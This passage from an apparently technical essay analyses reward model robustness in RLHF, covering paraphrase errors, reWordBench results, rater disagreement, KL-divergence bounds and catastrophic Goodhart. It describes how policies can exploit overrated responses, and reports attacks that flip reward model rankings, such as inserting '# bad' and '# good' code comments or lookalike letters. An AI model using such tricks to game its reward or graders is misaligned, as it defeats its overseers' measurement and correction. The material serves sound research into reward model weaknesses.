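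They showed that this happens with real networks trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They looked for the smallest changes to an image that would make people see a different digit, starting from the nearest image of another digit after small rotations and shifts. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They then tested a network with a proof that it labels 87% of test images correctly even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4. Its labels matched people's on 60% of the images their algorithm made within that limit, and on 12% of the images they adjusted by hand. The proof was valid, but it relied on the assumption that every image within the limit still showed the original digit. Among the networks they compared, the more robust ones had labels that differed from people's more often.

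Reward models for text make invariance errors too. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) paired similar instructions that need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. For each question, a reward model should score the right answer above the answer to the other question. Models with 7 billion parameters did so 53.6% of the time, barely better than chance, while people did so about 83% of the time. When matching a given answer to the right question, the models were right 49.4% of the time and people about 82%.

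Those were small models from early in the development of RLHF, but a newer type has the same weakness. Process reward models grade a solution to a mathematics problem step by step. According to *Reward Under Attack*, rewording a correct solution barely changes its grade, yet the models often fail to detect reasoning that the researchers corrupted on purpose. A developer who tested these models only with paraphrases would wrongly conclude that they were robust.

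The general theorem covers both sensitivity errors and invariance errors without distinguishing them, although fixing the first requires a less sensitive model and fixing the second requires a more sensitive one.

### All the wordings of one message

Sorting texts into meaning classes avoids the need to measure how far a meaning has moved. Each class contains all the texts that mean the same thing and so should get the same judgement. Treating paraphrases as zero distance apart satisfies the second requirement by definition. The adversarial risk at distance zero is then the total probability of the classes that contain at least one misjudged wording, rather than just the base error.

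The general theorem applies in one simple case. Suppose that 99.5% of a policy's responses to a prompt give the same message in different words, and that the reward model misjudges 1% of all responses. The other messages account for only 0.5% of responses, so some of the errors must be wordings of the main message. At least 99.5% of responses therefore have a misjudged paraphrase. This reasoning fails when responses are divided among many messages. The share of responses with a misjudged paraphrase then depends on how the errors are spread across those messages.

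If errors fell at random, with each wording having an independent 1% chance of being misjudged, a class of 300 wordings would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Making the model more accurate would not help much. At an error rate of one in a million, three million wordings would give the same 95%, and 22 separate choices between two synonyms produce more than four million. Almost every message would have a misjudged wording, whether or not text is concentrated.

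However, errors on paraphrases are probably not independent, because what causes an error on one wording can cause it on others. A reward model that has wrongly learned that a drug is dangerous will probably underrate every way of saying that it is safe. A reward model that favors long answers will overrate most long wordings of a bad answer. The table shows how much the pattern of errors matters when the base error is 1% and every class has 300 equally likely wordings.

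| How the errors are spread | Classes with a misjudged wording |
|---|---|
| 1% of wordings in every class, at random | 95% |
| 2% of wordings in half of the classes, at random | 50% |
| 10% of wordings in a tenth of the classes, at random | 10% |
| all wordings in 1% of the classes | 1% |

A test that uses only one wording of each message cannot tell these cases apart.

The paraphrase results for process reward models fit the lower rows better than the top one, and so does a result from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* used a language model to reword every response while keeping the content, and the reward models' preferences held up. But both results are averages over ordinary rewordings. A model could give the same judgment on 299 out of 300 wordings and still misjudge one wording in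 every class.

Measuring the spread takes many paraphrases of each item. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) uses this design, although it tests models that watch a robot and score its progress towards a written goal. It keeps the robot's behaviour fixed and rewords the goal. Its measures include the share of paraphrases that change the original verdict from failure to success or the reverse, and the share of items that receive both verdicts across their wordings.

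Two such measures together would test whether flips are independent in any reward model. Suppose 5% of paraphrases flip the verdict and each item has nine paraphrases. If flips were independent, about 37% of items would have at least one. If an item's paraphrases always flipped the verdict all together or not at all, only 5% would.

### What happened when researchers reworded the inputs

The most direct evidence on text reward models comes from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025). *reWordBench* builds on RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to rank the better of two responses to a prompt above the worse one. It applies 28 transformations that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some use fixed templates, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural variation, such as paraphrases and typing errors, and the rest target code, mathematics or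 safety. The paper tests ten of the highest-ranked models from December 2024, including seven that output scores and three generative judges.

They judged the models by rankings rather than scores because a transformation can affect quality. Putting ten quotation marks around a response makes it uglier, which might justify a lower score, but if both responses get the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

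The table shows how often two of the models ranked the better response first, before and after some of the transformations. The models are Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scorer with 8 billion parameters, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, a generative judge with 70 billion.

| Transformation | 8B scorer | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 93% → 92% |
| One word deleted from the prompt and from each response | 91% → 89% | 92% → 90% |
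| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Letters replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Code shortened by renaming variables and removing spaces | 93% → 91% | 99% → 96% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
| "# bad" after each line of both | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |

The number of changed tokens does not predict the damage. Renaming variables throughout a program hardly matters, but adding a short comment to each line of the worse program makes the scorer rate it above the better one in most cases. Adding the same comments to both programs has almost no effect. The models seem to have learned to treat comments as evidence of quality, a specific weakness that does not follow from the geometry of text.

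These figures put a lower limit on the adversarial risk at distance zero. On ordinary prompts, the 8B scorer misranked about 10% of the original pairs and 41% of the pairs with lookalike letters. Lookalike letters don't change what a person reads, so at least 41% of pairs have a version with the same meaning that the model misranks. The paraphrases alone give a lower limit of 25%. The true risk is probably higher, because Wu and colleagues tested only one version of each pair per transformation and did not search for the worst one. They expected attacks optimised against a particular model to do more damage.

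The results don't show that errors are independent. The scorer's accuracy fell from 91% to 75% under paraphrasing, so it went from right to wrong on at least 16% of pairs and at most 25%, the total it got wrong after paraphrasing. If errors were independent, the share would be about 23%, but if every pair the scorer got wrong at first stayed wrong, it would be 16%. The rise in errors also contradicts the simple calculation's assumption that every wording has the same chance of an error. The paraphrases were harder for the scorer than the originals, possibly because models have become overfitted to RewardBench.

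Some of the changed rankings may also be correct, because a paraphrase can change the meaning. Wu and colleagues checked a few paraphrases by hand but cannot guarantee that all of them keep the meaning. In their example, converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which is a worse answer to a request for two ocean animals. For three of the transformations, including this one, they accepted a rewrite only if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.7. In Frias's audit, which used a different embedding model, all 56 edits that broke the meaning would have passed that test.

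The researchers also tried to make a reward model treat paraphrases alike. They trained it on responses with human ratings and added a penalty proportional to the squared difference between its scores for a response and for a paraphrase of it. If this worked perfectly, the model would judge either all wordings of a message correctly or all of them incorrectly, and the risk at distance zero would fall to the base error. On ordinary chat, the drop in accuracy from paraphrasing shrank from 5.0 to 1.4 percentage points. The average drop over all transformations shrank from 15.3 to 7.9, so training only on paraphrases also helped with quite different kinds of changes.

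The benefit varied by category. On chat questions that depend on subtle differences, the drop from paraphrasing shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, and on code and mathematics it grew slightly. Accuracy on the original pairs fell in all four categories, by between 1.7 and 5.7 points. One possible explanation is excessive invariance, since a penalty on score differences applies even when a paraphrase has changed the meaning. Wu and colleagues did not test for this.

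## What counts as an error for a model that outputs a score

The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues applies to any set of bad inputs, but someone has to define that set. A reward model's scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and people have no agreed true score for a single response. Whether a score of 3.7 is an error therefore depends on what you compare it with, and so does the base error.

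### Three candidate error sets

A misordered pair consists of a prompt x and two responses, A and B, where A is better but r(x, A) < r(x, B). This definition requires knowing which response is better, but not the true score of either. Most reward model benchmarks measure such errors. Under this definition, the theorem's inputs are pairs, so a nearby error may come from editing either response.

A response is overrated if its score r(x, y) exceeds its true score r\*(x, y) by more than a margin m. One can try to define r\* by inverting the Bradley–Terry formula. If 88% of raters would prefer one response to another, its true score should be two points higher. To turn these differences into scores, one can shift both r and r\* so that each averages zero over the policy's responses to a prompt. The definition fails if preferences are circular, with most raters preferring A to B, B to C and C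 to A.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, use a similar zero point in training. They push the scores in each batch to sum to zero, which restrains abnormally large scores.

An upset is a poor response that scores above a good one. Identifying upsets requires someone to label responses as good or poor, but not to say how much better one is than another. To define errors as single responses rather than pairs, one can count each poor response that scores above a fixed threshold, such as the median score of the good responses to the same prompt. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) uses a pairwise version. Most of its attacks edit a response that raters rejected, and succeed if the edited response outscores the one the raters chose.

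The three sets can differ. In the table below, the true scores are 2 for a good response, 0 for a middling one and −2 for a poor one, and the margin for overrating is 1.

| Scores for good, middling, poor | Misordered pair | Overrated response | Upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.7, −1.1 | yes | no | no |
| 0.8, 0, −0.8 | no | yes | no |
| 0.5, −1.2, 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |

The model in the second row only understates how much the responses differ. It would still pick the best one every time.

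### Why underrated responses do not attract a policy

The theorem counts an error the same way whether the score is too high or too low. Suppose a reward model gives very low scores to 1% of responses, all of them good, and scores everything else correctly. Its base error is 1%, so if responses are concentrated, nearly every response has an underrated one close by. But a policy that switched to the underrated response would lose reward, so training for high scores moves the policy away from these errors.

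Overrating does much more harm than underrating in best-of-N sampling. In the earlier example with 30 samples, when the model badly overrated 1% of responses, an overrated response won 26% of the time. If the model badly underrates 1% instead, an underrated response wins only if all 30 samples are underrated, which practically never happens. When underrating does harm, the user usually just gets the second-best response.

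Underrating does more harm when it covers a whole class of good responses. If a reward model underrates every refusal, a policy will learn to answer requests it should refuse, even though the reward model never overrated those answers. A ranking test cannot distinguish this failure from overrating. If B scores g points above A but should score h points below it, the errors on the two responses differ by g + h, whether B's score is too high or A's is too low.

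Tamber and colleagues' defence penalises the reward model when misspellings, token swaps or inserted sentences raise a text's score, but not when they lower it.

### How often leading models misorder responses

According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), scores on the original RewardBench are already close to saturation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower. In five of its six subject areas, a reward model is right when it scores the one correct response above the three others, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

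Correctness in *RewardBench 2* depends little on taste. For precise instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u", a program checked whether each response complied. For mathematics, the researchers found candidate answers by majority vote among models and checked every item by hand. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate.

The highest scores in comparisons published in 2026 are as follows.

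| Test | What decides the correct answer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | mostly programs, checks by hand and language models | 85.0% |
| RM-Bench | correctness of content, despite differences in style | 96.0% |
| JudgeBench | factual and logical correctness | 85.2% |
| PPE, preference part | human votes | 70.6% |

The RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench figures come from *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Its judges are language models that follow a written evaluation procedure and can consult rubrics or run checks. With extra material for each question, the RewardBench 2 figure rises to 86.0%, and another system reached 93.1% on JudgeBench. The only proprietary judges in that comparison are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so newer models may do better. The RM-Bench figure, quoted in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), is for an 8-billion-parameter scorer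 trained on 40 million preference pairs. An earlier model of the same size from the same series scored 64.7%.

A failure on a four-way question means that at least one of the three wrong responses outscored the right one. The 2025 model with the highest overall score in *RewardBench 2* failed 33.7% of the questions on precise instructions, so it misordered between 11% and 34% of the pairs of right and wrong responses. People could hardly dispute these errors, because whether a response contains the letter u, for example, is not a matter of preference.

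Reward models do worse at predicting human votes. *DualEval* (2026) tested two on pairs for which a person had picked a winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner for 87.5% of mathematics pairs, 73.9% of coding pairs and 74.2% of general pairs. A public model was right on 70.8%, 57.3% and 59.6%, respectively.

### How often people agree

Reward models fall short of full accuracy on human votes partly because the voters disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% on an early Anthropic data set. It also analyses MultiPref, where several people judge each pair, and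 reports that raters took opposite sides on 45.64% of pairs. Agreement was much higher on harmlessness, where raters were fully consistent on 87.11% of examples.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had initially rated one response much better and 58.6% when they had rated it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the true overall rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%.

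The study of research reports treats the 71.4% agreement between its experts as a practical upper bound on a model's accuracy. Its own model reached 65.68%, and the paper attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous pairs, though a quite different explanation also fits the data. But a model's accuracy can exceed the agreement between two experts, because the model can learn which answer is more popular, while any single expert sometimes gives the less popular one.

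| Explanation | Two experts agree | Three experts agree | Best possible match to a three-expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits experts 83 to 17 | 71% | 57% | 92% |
| Experts always agree on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest | 71% | 57% | 71% |

If the first explanation is right, every pair has a favoured answer and the model has a lot left to learn. If the second is right, more than half the pairs have no favoured answer. Three votes per pair are too few to tell which explanation is right, but ten could be enough. With ten votes, most pairs would split about eight to two under the first explanation, while under the second, many would split ten to nothing and many others about evenly.

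### Unavoidable error or no correct answer

The theorem assumes a function c that gives the correct judgement for every input. Prescott and colleagues point out that their definition of adversarial risk, which has the same form, does not apply when an input can have more than one label. Whether disagreement between raters breaks this assumption depends on what the reward model is supposed to predict.

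Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B. If the target is the share of people who prefer A, the correct output is a score for A that is 0.41 points higher than the score for B. A reward model that outputs exactly this lead makes no error, even though it mispredicts 40% of individual votes. With this target, disagreement between people limits accuracy on a benchmark but doesn't add to the base error.

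If the target is what the particular user wants, and the model doesn't know who that is, some error is unavoidable. Any ranking of A and B will be wrong for at least 40% of users. Explaining this error doesn't require a theorem about nearby inputs, because the very same text is right for one user and wrong for another. Telling the model more about the user could remove the error, but reducing concentration would not. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that people often disagree about length, format, taste and how to refuse a request, all of which could depend on the user.

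Even when every user has a clear preference, developers have to choose how to combine those preferences. If 60% of users slightly prefer response A to response B but the other 40% find A useless, a majority vote favours A, while average satisfaction may favour B. If it does, a model that ranks A first has this pair in its error set under average satisfaction but not under majority vote. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Bradley–Terry training on mixed groups of raters implicitly follows another rule, the Borda count, which ranks a response by how often it beats the alternatives.

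Some votes may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) distinguish genuine preferences from answers given without an opinion, preferences made up on the spot, and measurement faults, such as a question that people read differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the data they examined, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

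If nobody has an opinion on a pair, calling either ranking an error would be arbitrary. The error set can exclude such pairs, and the theorem still applies to the rest, with a smaller base error. Counting every mispredicted vote as an error would make the base error look much larger than it is.

### Errors where labels are uncertain

The theorems that limit robustness for images allow errors to fall anywhere, including places where few trained classifiers would make them. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) prove that when two classes form Gaussian clusters, the error region that expands least is a half-space on the far side of one cluster, away from the other class. Almost any learning method would classify those inputs correctly and would be more likely to err near the boundary between the classes.

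The difference affects the bound. Suppose the clusters have a standard deviation of 1 and their centres are 6 apart. If errors fill the outermost 1% of inputs on one side, expanding that region by a distance of 1 covers 7.3% of inputs. If they instead fill a band around the boundary that also holds 1% of inputs, the same expansion covers 9.3%.

To find out where errors are plausible, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, a data set that records how several people labelled each CIFAR-10 test image. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

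1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

This measure is 0 if everyone chose the assigned label, 1 if another label was equally popular, and 2 if everyone chose the same other label. It averaged below 0.1 over all test images and between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassified.

They then repeated the search for the error region that expands least, but considered only regions with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and a base error of 8%, the estimated limit on accuracy under attack fell from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%, so the new limit accounts for about a third of the gap between the original limit and that network's accuracy. The new limit also depends on an assumption about where learned classifiers make mistakes,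 whereas the original limit covers every classifier.

In another test, a network's accuracy rose from 89.7% to 90.3% when it abstained on the 2% of images with the highest label uncertainty. This implies that it had misclassified about 40% of those images, compared with about 10% of all images, but the 2% accounted for only about 8% of its errors.

Reward models also seem to err more often on doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues built a model that produces a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. On a test of helpfulness, it ranked 80.8% of pairs correctly, and 88.1% when the 30% of pairs with the least decisive scores were left out. More than half of its errors were therefore in that 30%. Decisiveness reflects the model's uncertainty, not the raters', but the two are related. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 37.6% of responses on which raters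 roughly agreed and 55.5% of those on which they differed by at least two points out of four.

The relation is too unreliable to locate the errors. *Diverging Preferences* reports that reward models give similar score gaps to pairs that raters disagree on and pairs that they agree on. The questions on precise instructions are also a clear counterexample, because the leading models in *RewardBench 2* did badly on them even though their correct answers are certain.

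Raters also disagree much more often about preferences than about image labels. For a choice between two responses, label uncertainty is twice the share of raters who chose the less popular one. The agreement rate for research reports implies an average between 0.35 and 0.57, depending on which explanation in the table is right. A typical pair is therefore more uncertain than the images that networks get wrong, so requiring an uncertainty of 0.17 would rule out very few error regions. A useful threshold would have to come from the label uncertainty of pairs that reward models actually misorder, which none of these works measures.

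Errors on uncertain pairs also do the least damage. If raters are evenly split because two responses are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. A tighter bound based on such errors would be of little use for estimating how close a response is to an upset, where a clearly worse response outscores a better one.

### How the guarantee weakens as the error set shrinks

Narrowing the error set from all misjudged responses to severe, overrated ones lowers its probability, ε. For independent tokens, McDiarmid's inequality shows how the distance changes. If f is a function of n independent tokens that changes by at most 1 when one token changes, and a is its average, then

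P(f ≤ a − b) ≤ exp(−2b²/n).

As with the bound for dependent tokens, let f be the distance from a text to the nearest member of the error set. Setting b = a then shows that the average distance satisfies

a ≤ √(n · ln(1/ε) / 2).

The table applies this to texts of 2,048 tokens.

| Probability of the error set | Average distance is at most | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 tokens | 3.4% |
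| 1 in a million | 119 tokens | 5.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 146 tokens | 7.1% |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 320 tokens | 16% |
| e⁻²⁰⁴⁸ | 1,448 tokens | 71% |

Removing the underrated half of the errors would halve ε from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise the bound only from 69 tokens to 74. The guarantee weakens seriously only when ε falls exponentially with length. If ε = exp(−cn) for a constant c, the bound is n · √(c/2), a fixed share of the text's length. Once c reaches 2, the bound is at least n, which is useless because two texts of length n can't differ in more than n positions.

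Severe errors could easily be that rare in ordinary text. Suppose that changing one token shifts the overrating by at most 0.01 points, and that the average overrating is zero. By the same inequality, the chance that a text of 2,048 independent tokens is overrated by at least one point is at most about 1 in 17,000. For at least three points, the chance is at most e⁻⁸⁷. If the margin grows in proportion to the length of the text, this bound falls exponentially with length.

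An error can be rare and still be only a few changes away from any text. In the earlier example of a reward model that adds ten points for a rare final symbol, suppose the symbol has a probability of one in a billion. The bound is 146 tokens, but every text is at most one change from an error. Suppose instead that an error requires particular tokens at 205 positions, each with a 1% chance of already being right. The average distance to an error is then about 203 tokens, and it grows with the length of the text if the number of required positions does. Knowing ε alone isn't enough to tell which kind of error a model has, but a policy that produces only errors must have a KL divergence of at least ln(1/ε).

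Putting a benchmark's error rate into this formula would also be a mistake. The formula assumes that each token is drawn independently, which produces gibberish. Reward models usually give gibberish low scores, correctly, so the share they overrate could be far below 1%. The benchmark errors occur on coherent responses, for which no one has proved the bound.

### Which base errors are known to be above zero

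Programs and manual checks have confirmed many misordered pairs. The same tests also show that upsets occur, if a wrong answer to a mathematics question counts as poor and a right one as good.

Whether a model must overrate some responses depends on the margin that counts as an error. If r and r\* both average zero over the policy's responses, so do the errors, and any imperfect model therefore overrates some responses by at least a little. It need not overrate any by, say, two points. Even an upset doesn't show that the bad response was overrated, because the good response's score may have been too low. Human ratings are a poor substitute for r\* because raters often disagree. In HelpSteer2, a data set in which several people rate each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found ratings at least two points apart for 43.49% of responses.

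The known error rates also apply to the test responses, not to those of any particular policy. Malik and colleagues collected responses from 20 models, and for some subjects they instructed a model to write subtle errors. A policy that always answers an easy prompt correctly might never produce a response that the reward model overrates, and the base error for that prompt would then be zero. But a test cannot establish that the error is zero, because even a perfect score on 1,865 randomly chosen cases would be compatible with an error rate of 0.16%. At that rate, the bound for independent tokens is 81 changes instead of 69.

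## What changes when a policy searches for high scores

The concentration theorems put an upper limit on how far an attacker has to move a given input to reach an error. A policy in training has no given input to stay close to, and the KL penalty limits only how far its distribution moves from the original policy's. The penalty for a response depends on how likely the original policy was to write it, not on how closely it resembles other responses.

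### What it costs to move into the error set

Let π₀ be a policy's distribution over responses to a prompt before training, and π its distribution afterwards. The KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all responses y. For each response the new policy writes, one takes the logarithm of how many times more common it has become, then averages. The result, in nats, is zero if nothing has changed and infinite if the new policy ever writes something the original never would.

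Suppose that a set of errors E has probability ε under π₀ and that the trained policy produces only responses in E. The divergence is smallest when every response in E becomes 1/ε times as likely as before. Every logarithm in the sum is then ln(1/ε), and so is the divergence. Moving entirely into a set that had probability 1% under π₀ therefore requires a divergence of at least 4.6 nats, and for a set with probability one in a million the minimum is 13.8 nats.

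This calculation doesn't use a distance metric, so the result is the same whether the errors are a few tokens away from ordinary responses or have nothing in common with them. It also holds whether or not text is concentrated.

Moving only part of the way is cheaper. A policy that writes errors with probability q pays at least

q · ln(q/ε) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

For errors to make up half of all responses, the policy must diverge from its starting distribution by 1.6 nats if they started at 1% and by 6.2 nats if they started at one in a million. These figures are totals over all the tokens in a response. A divergence of 4.6 nats spread over 400 tokens is 0.0115 nats per token, about the same as shifting one 50–50 choice between two tokens to 58–42.

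### Selecting responses and training on scores

Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of responses, and a developer draws 100 samples and returns the one with the highest score. The probability that at least one sample is overrated is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, but the user sees an overrated response only if it outscores all the others. An overrated response that scores above 95% of sound responses has a 0.6% chance of beating 99 of them, while one that scores above 99.9% has a 91% chance. Choosing the best of 100 samples therefore mostly selects overrated responses whose scores are at the very top of the range.

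Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that best-of-N sampling moves the distribution by at most

ln N − (N − 1)/N

nats, under mild conditions on the reward. Several earlier papers had treated this upper bound as the exact value, which it is only when scores vary continuously and no two responses share one. To see where it comes from, rank all responses by score on a scale from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of N has density N · uᴺ⁻¹ at rank u. The KL divergence between these two distributions is the bound. For 100 samples it is 3.6 nats.

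Best-of-N sampling can make a set of responses at most N times as common as it was, because the density N · uᴺ⁻¹ is never greater than N. With 100 samples, errors that occurred in one in a million responses can rise to at most one in 10,000.

Training with a KL penalty has no such ceiling. If the penalty has weight β, the policy that best balances reward against penalty gives each response a probability proportional to

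π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose the overrated responses all score Δ points more than the rest, which all score the same. The formula then multiplies the odds of an overrated response by exp(Δ/β). Suppose also that 1% of responses start out overrated and that Δ = 2. With β = 0.5, the odds rise by a factor of 55 and the share of overrated responses rises to 36%. Reducing β to 0.2 raises the factor to about 22,000 and the share to 99.6%.

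The next table compares what it takes to reach error sets of different sizes. The third column gives the score advantage at which errors make up half of the best policy's responses.

| Probability of the error set | KL cost of writing only errors | Advantage needed when β = 0.1 | Samples for an even chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats | 0.46 points | 69 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 nats | 1.4 points | 690,000 |
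| 1 in a billion | 20.7 nats | 2.1 points | 690 million |
| e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 nats | 10 points | about 2 × 10⁴³ |

The required KL divergence and advantage grow with the logarithm of 1/ε, while the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. A policy that already targets a set of errors can therefore produce them often within a KL limit, even when sampling would almost never find them. For example, best-of-100 sampling can reach a KL divergence of up to 3.6 nats. If a policy used the same divergence only to make one-in-a-million errors more likely, it could produce them 31% of the time, about 3,000 times as often as best-of-100 sampling can.

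### Whether training finds the errors

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it fully succeeded. In practice, the policy learns from the scores of responses it has sampled. If a training run scores a million responses, the chance that any of them belongs to a one-in-a-billion set of errors is 0.1%. If those errors had a three-point advantage and β were 0.1, the best policy would write almost nothing else, but the run would probably never sample one.

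Whether training finds an error depends on how the reward model scores partial versions of it. Suppose that an error consists of particular tokens at 20 positions, each of which the original policy picks 1% of the time, independently. The complete pattern has probability 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reward model adds ten points for the complete pattern and nothing for part of it, no training run will find it. If it instead adds half a point for each of the 20 tokens, training can learn each one separately, because about 18% of ordinary responses contain at least one and score slightly higher for it. With β = 0.1, the best policy picks each token 60% of the time, so an average response has 12 of the 20 and gets about six undeserved points. This policy's KL divergence from the original is 42 nats.

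Both reward models give the complete pattern ten points, and the original policy is equally likely to produce it in either case. The general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues uses only the probability of the error set and the concentration of the inputs, so its result is the same for both. An attacker who can read the reward model's weights might find even the all-or-nothing pattern, but a policy normally receives only scores.

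### From KL divergence to token changes

For independent tokens, an inequality of Katalin Marton's connects the policy's movement in nats to the attacker's movement in tokens. If π₀ draws n tokens independently, one can pair each response from π with a response from π₀ so that the average number of positions at which they differ is at most

√(n · KL(π‖π₀) / 2).

The proof goes through the text one token at a time, pairing the two policies' choices so that they agree as often as possible. By Pinsker's inequality, the chance that they disagree at a given position is at most √(k/2), where k is the KL divergence at that position. The values of k add up to the total divergence, and for a given total, the sum of their square roots is largest when every position has the same k. With 400 tokens and a total divergence of 4.6 nats, the policies therefore disagree on at most about 30 tokens on average.

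The inequality also yields a concentration result, by the argument Dohmatob used for classifiers. If π is π₀ restricted to the errors, the average distance from an ordinary response to an error is at most √(n · ln(1/ε)/2), the same bound McDiarmid's inequality gave. So for independent tokens, the claim that errors lie close to ordinary text is a special case of a limit on how far a policy can move for a given number of nats.

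The limit works in one direction only, since a small change in tokens can produce a large KL divergence. In the earlier example, an attacker gains ten undeserved points by changing the last token to a rare symbol. If the original policy gives that symbol a probability of one in a billion, always ending with it adds 20.7 nats of divergence. If the original policy never writes the symbol, the divergence is infinite.

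When tokens depend on one another, a policy can also change many tokens while its KL divergence from the original policy stays small. Consider a policy that answers in 400 tokens, half the time in English and half the time in French. Switching entirely to English gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The inequality for independent tokens would limit the average change to 12 tokens, but half the responses have to change language, so the true average is close to 200. Likewise, a policy that refuses a borderline request 10% of the time can switch to refusing it every time with a divergence of 2.3 nats, although refusals share hardly any wording with answers.

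The attacker in the theorems and the policy in RLHF can reach different errors. The attacker has to stay close to the starting text but can use responses the policy would never write, whereas the policy can move to responses very unlike its usual ones if it already writes them occasionally. A proof that no error lies within 50 token changes of an ordinary response would stop the attacker, but the policy could still move to errors further away.

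### How much a policy can gain for its nats

Mroueh also limits how much reward a policy can gain. Suppose that scores under the original policy are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme scores are no more common than for a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. Then no policy can raise the average score by more than

σ · √(2 · KL(π‖π₀)).

The limit on the gain is 3.0σ for 4.6 nats and 5.3σ for 13.8 nats. A better training algorithm cannot beat this limit, because for a given number of nats the limit depends only on the original policy's scores. For best-of-100 sampling the limit is 2.7σ, and the actual gain is 2.5σ if scores are exactly normal.

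The same inequality holds for any other quantity that varies between responses, including how much the reward model overrates each one. If that amount is sub-Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a policy that moves 4.6 nats can raise the average overrating by at most 1.5 points. This justifies the KL penalty without relying on any distance between texts, though the justification depends on how common extreme errors are.

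*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) covers the case where extreme errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the original policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy produces outputs scoring above a high threshold t with probability c/t, which raises the average reward by about c or more.

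As an example, suppose that the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, and let c be 10.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t after the change | Cost if the tail is 1/t³ | Cost if the tail is e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | about 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy gains at least ten points with almost no KL divergence. If the reward above t comes from error, users get no benefit, since nearly all responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, although the policy is about as good as it was before training. With the exponential tail, the same construction requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats whatever the threshold.

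They also proved that weakening the KL penalty can raise the policy's true quality without limit. This holds when the reward model's score is true quality plus error, both are light-tailed, the two are independent, and quality has no upper limit. The optimal policy weights each response by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This weight equals exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β), and because quality and error are independent, the first factor raises quality regardless of how the second affects error.

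To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 short texts by the chat model Llama 7B-chat with the larger one. The scores on the chat model's texts were close to normally distributed, and most of the other evidence also pointed to light tails. But 16,000 samples cannot reveal much about events rarer than about one in 10,000, so they mostly miss the rare scores that would matter most when a policy searches for high ones. A policy can move entirely into a one-in-a-billion set at a KL divergence of 20.7 nats.

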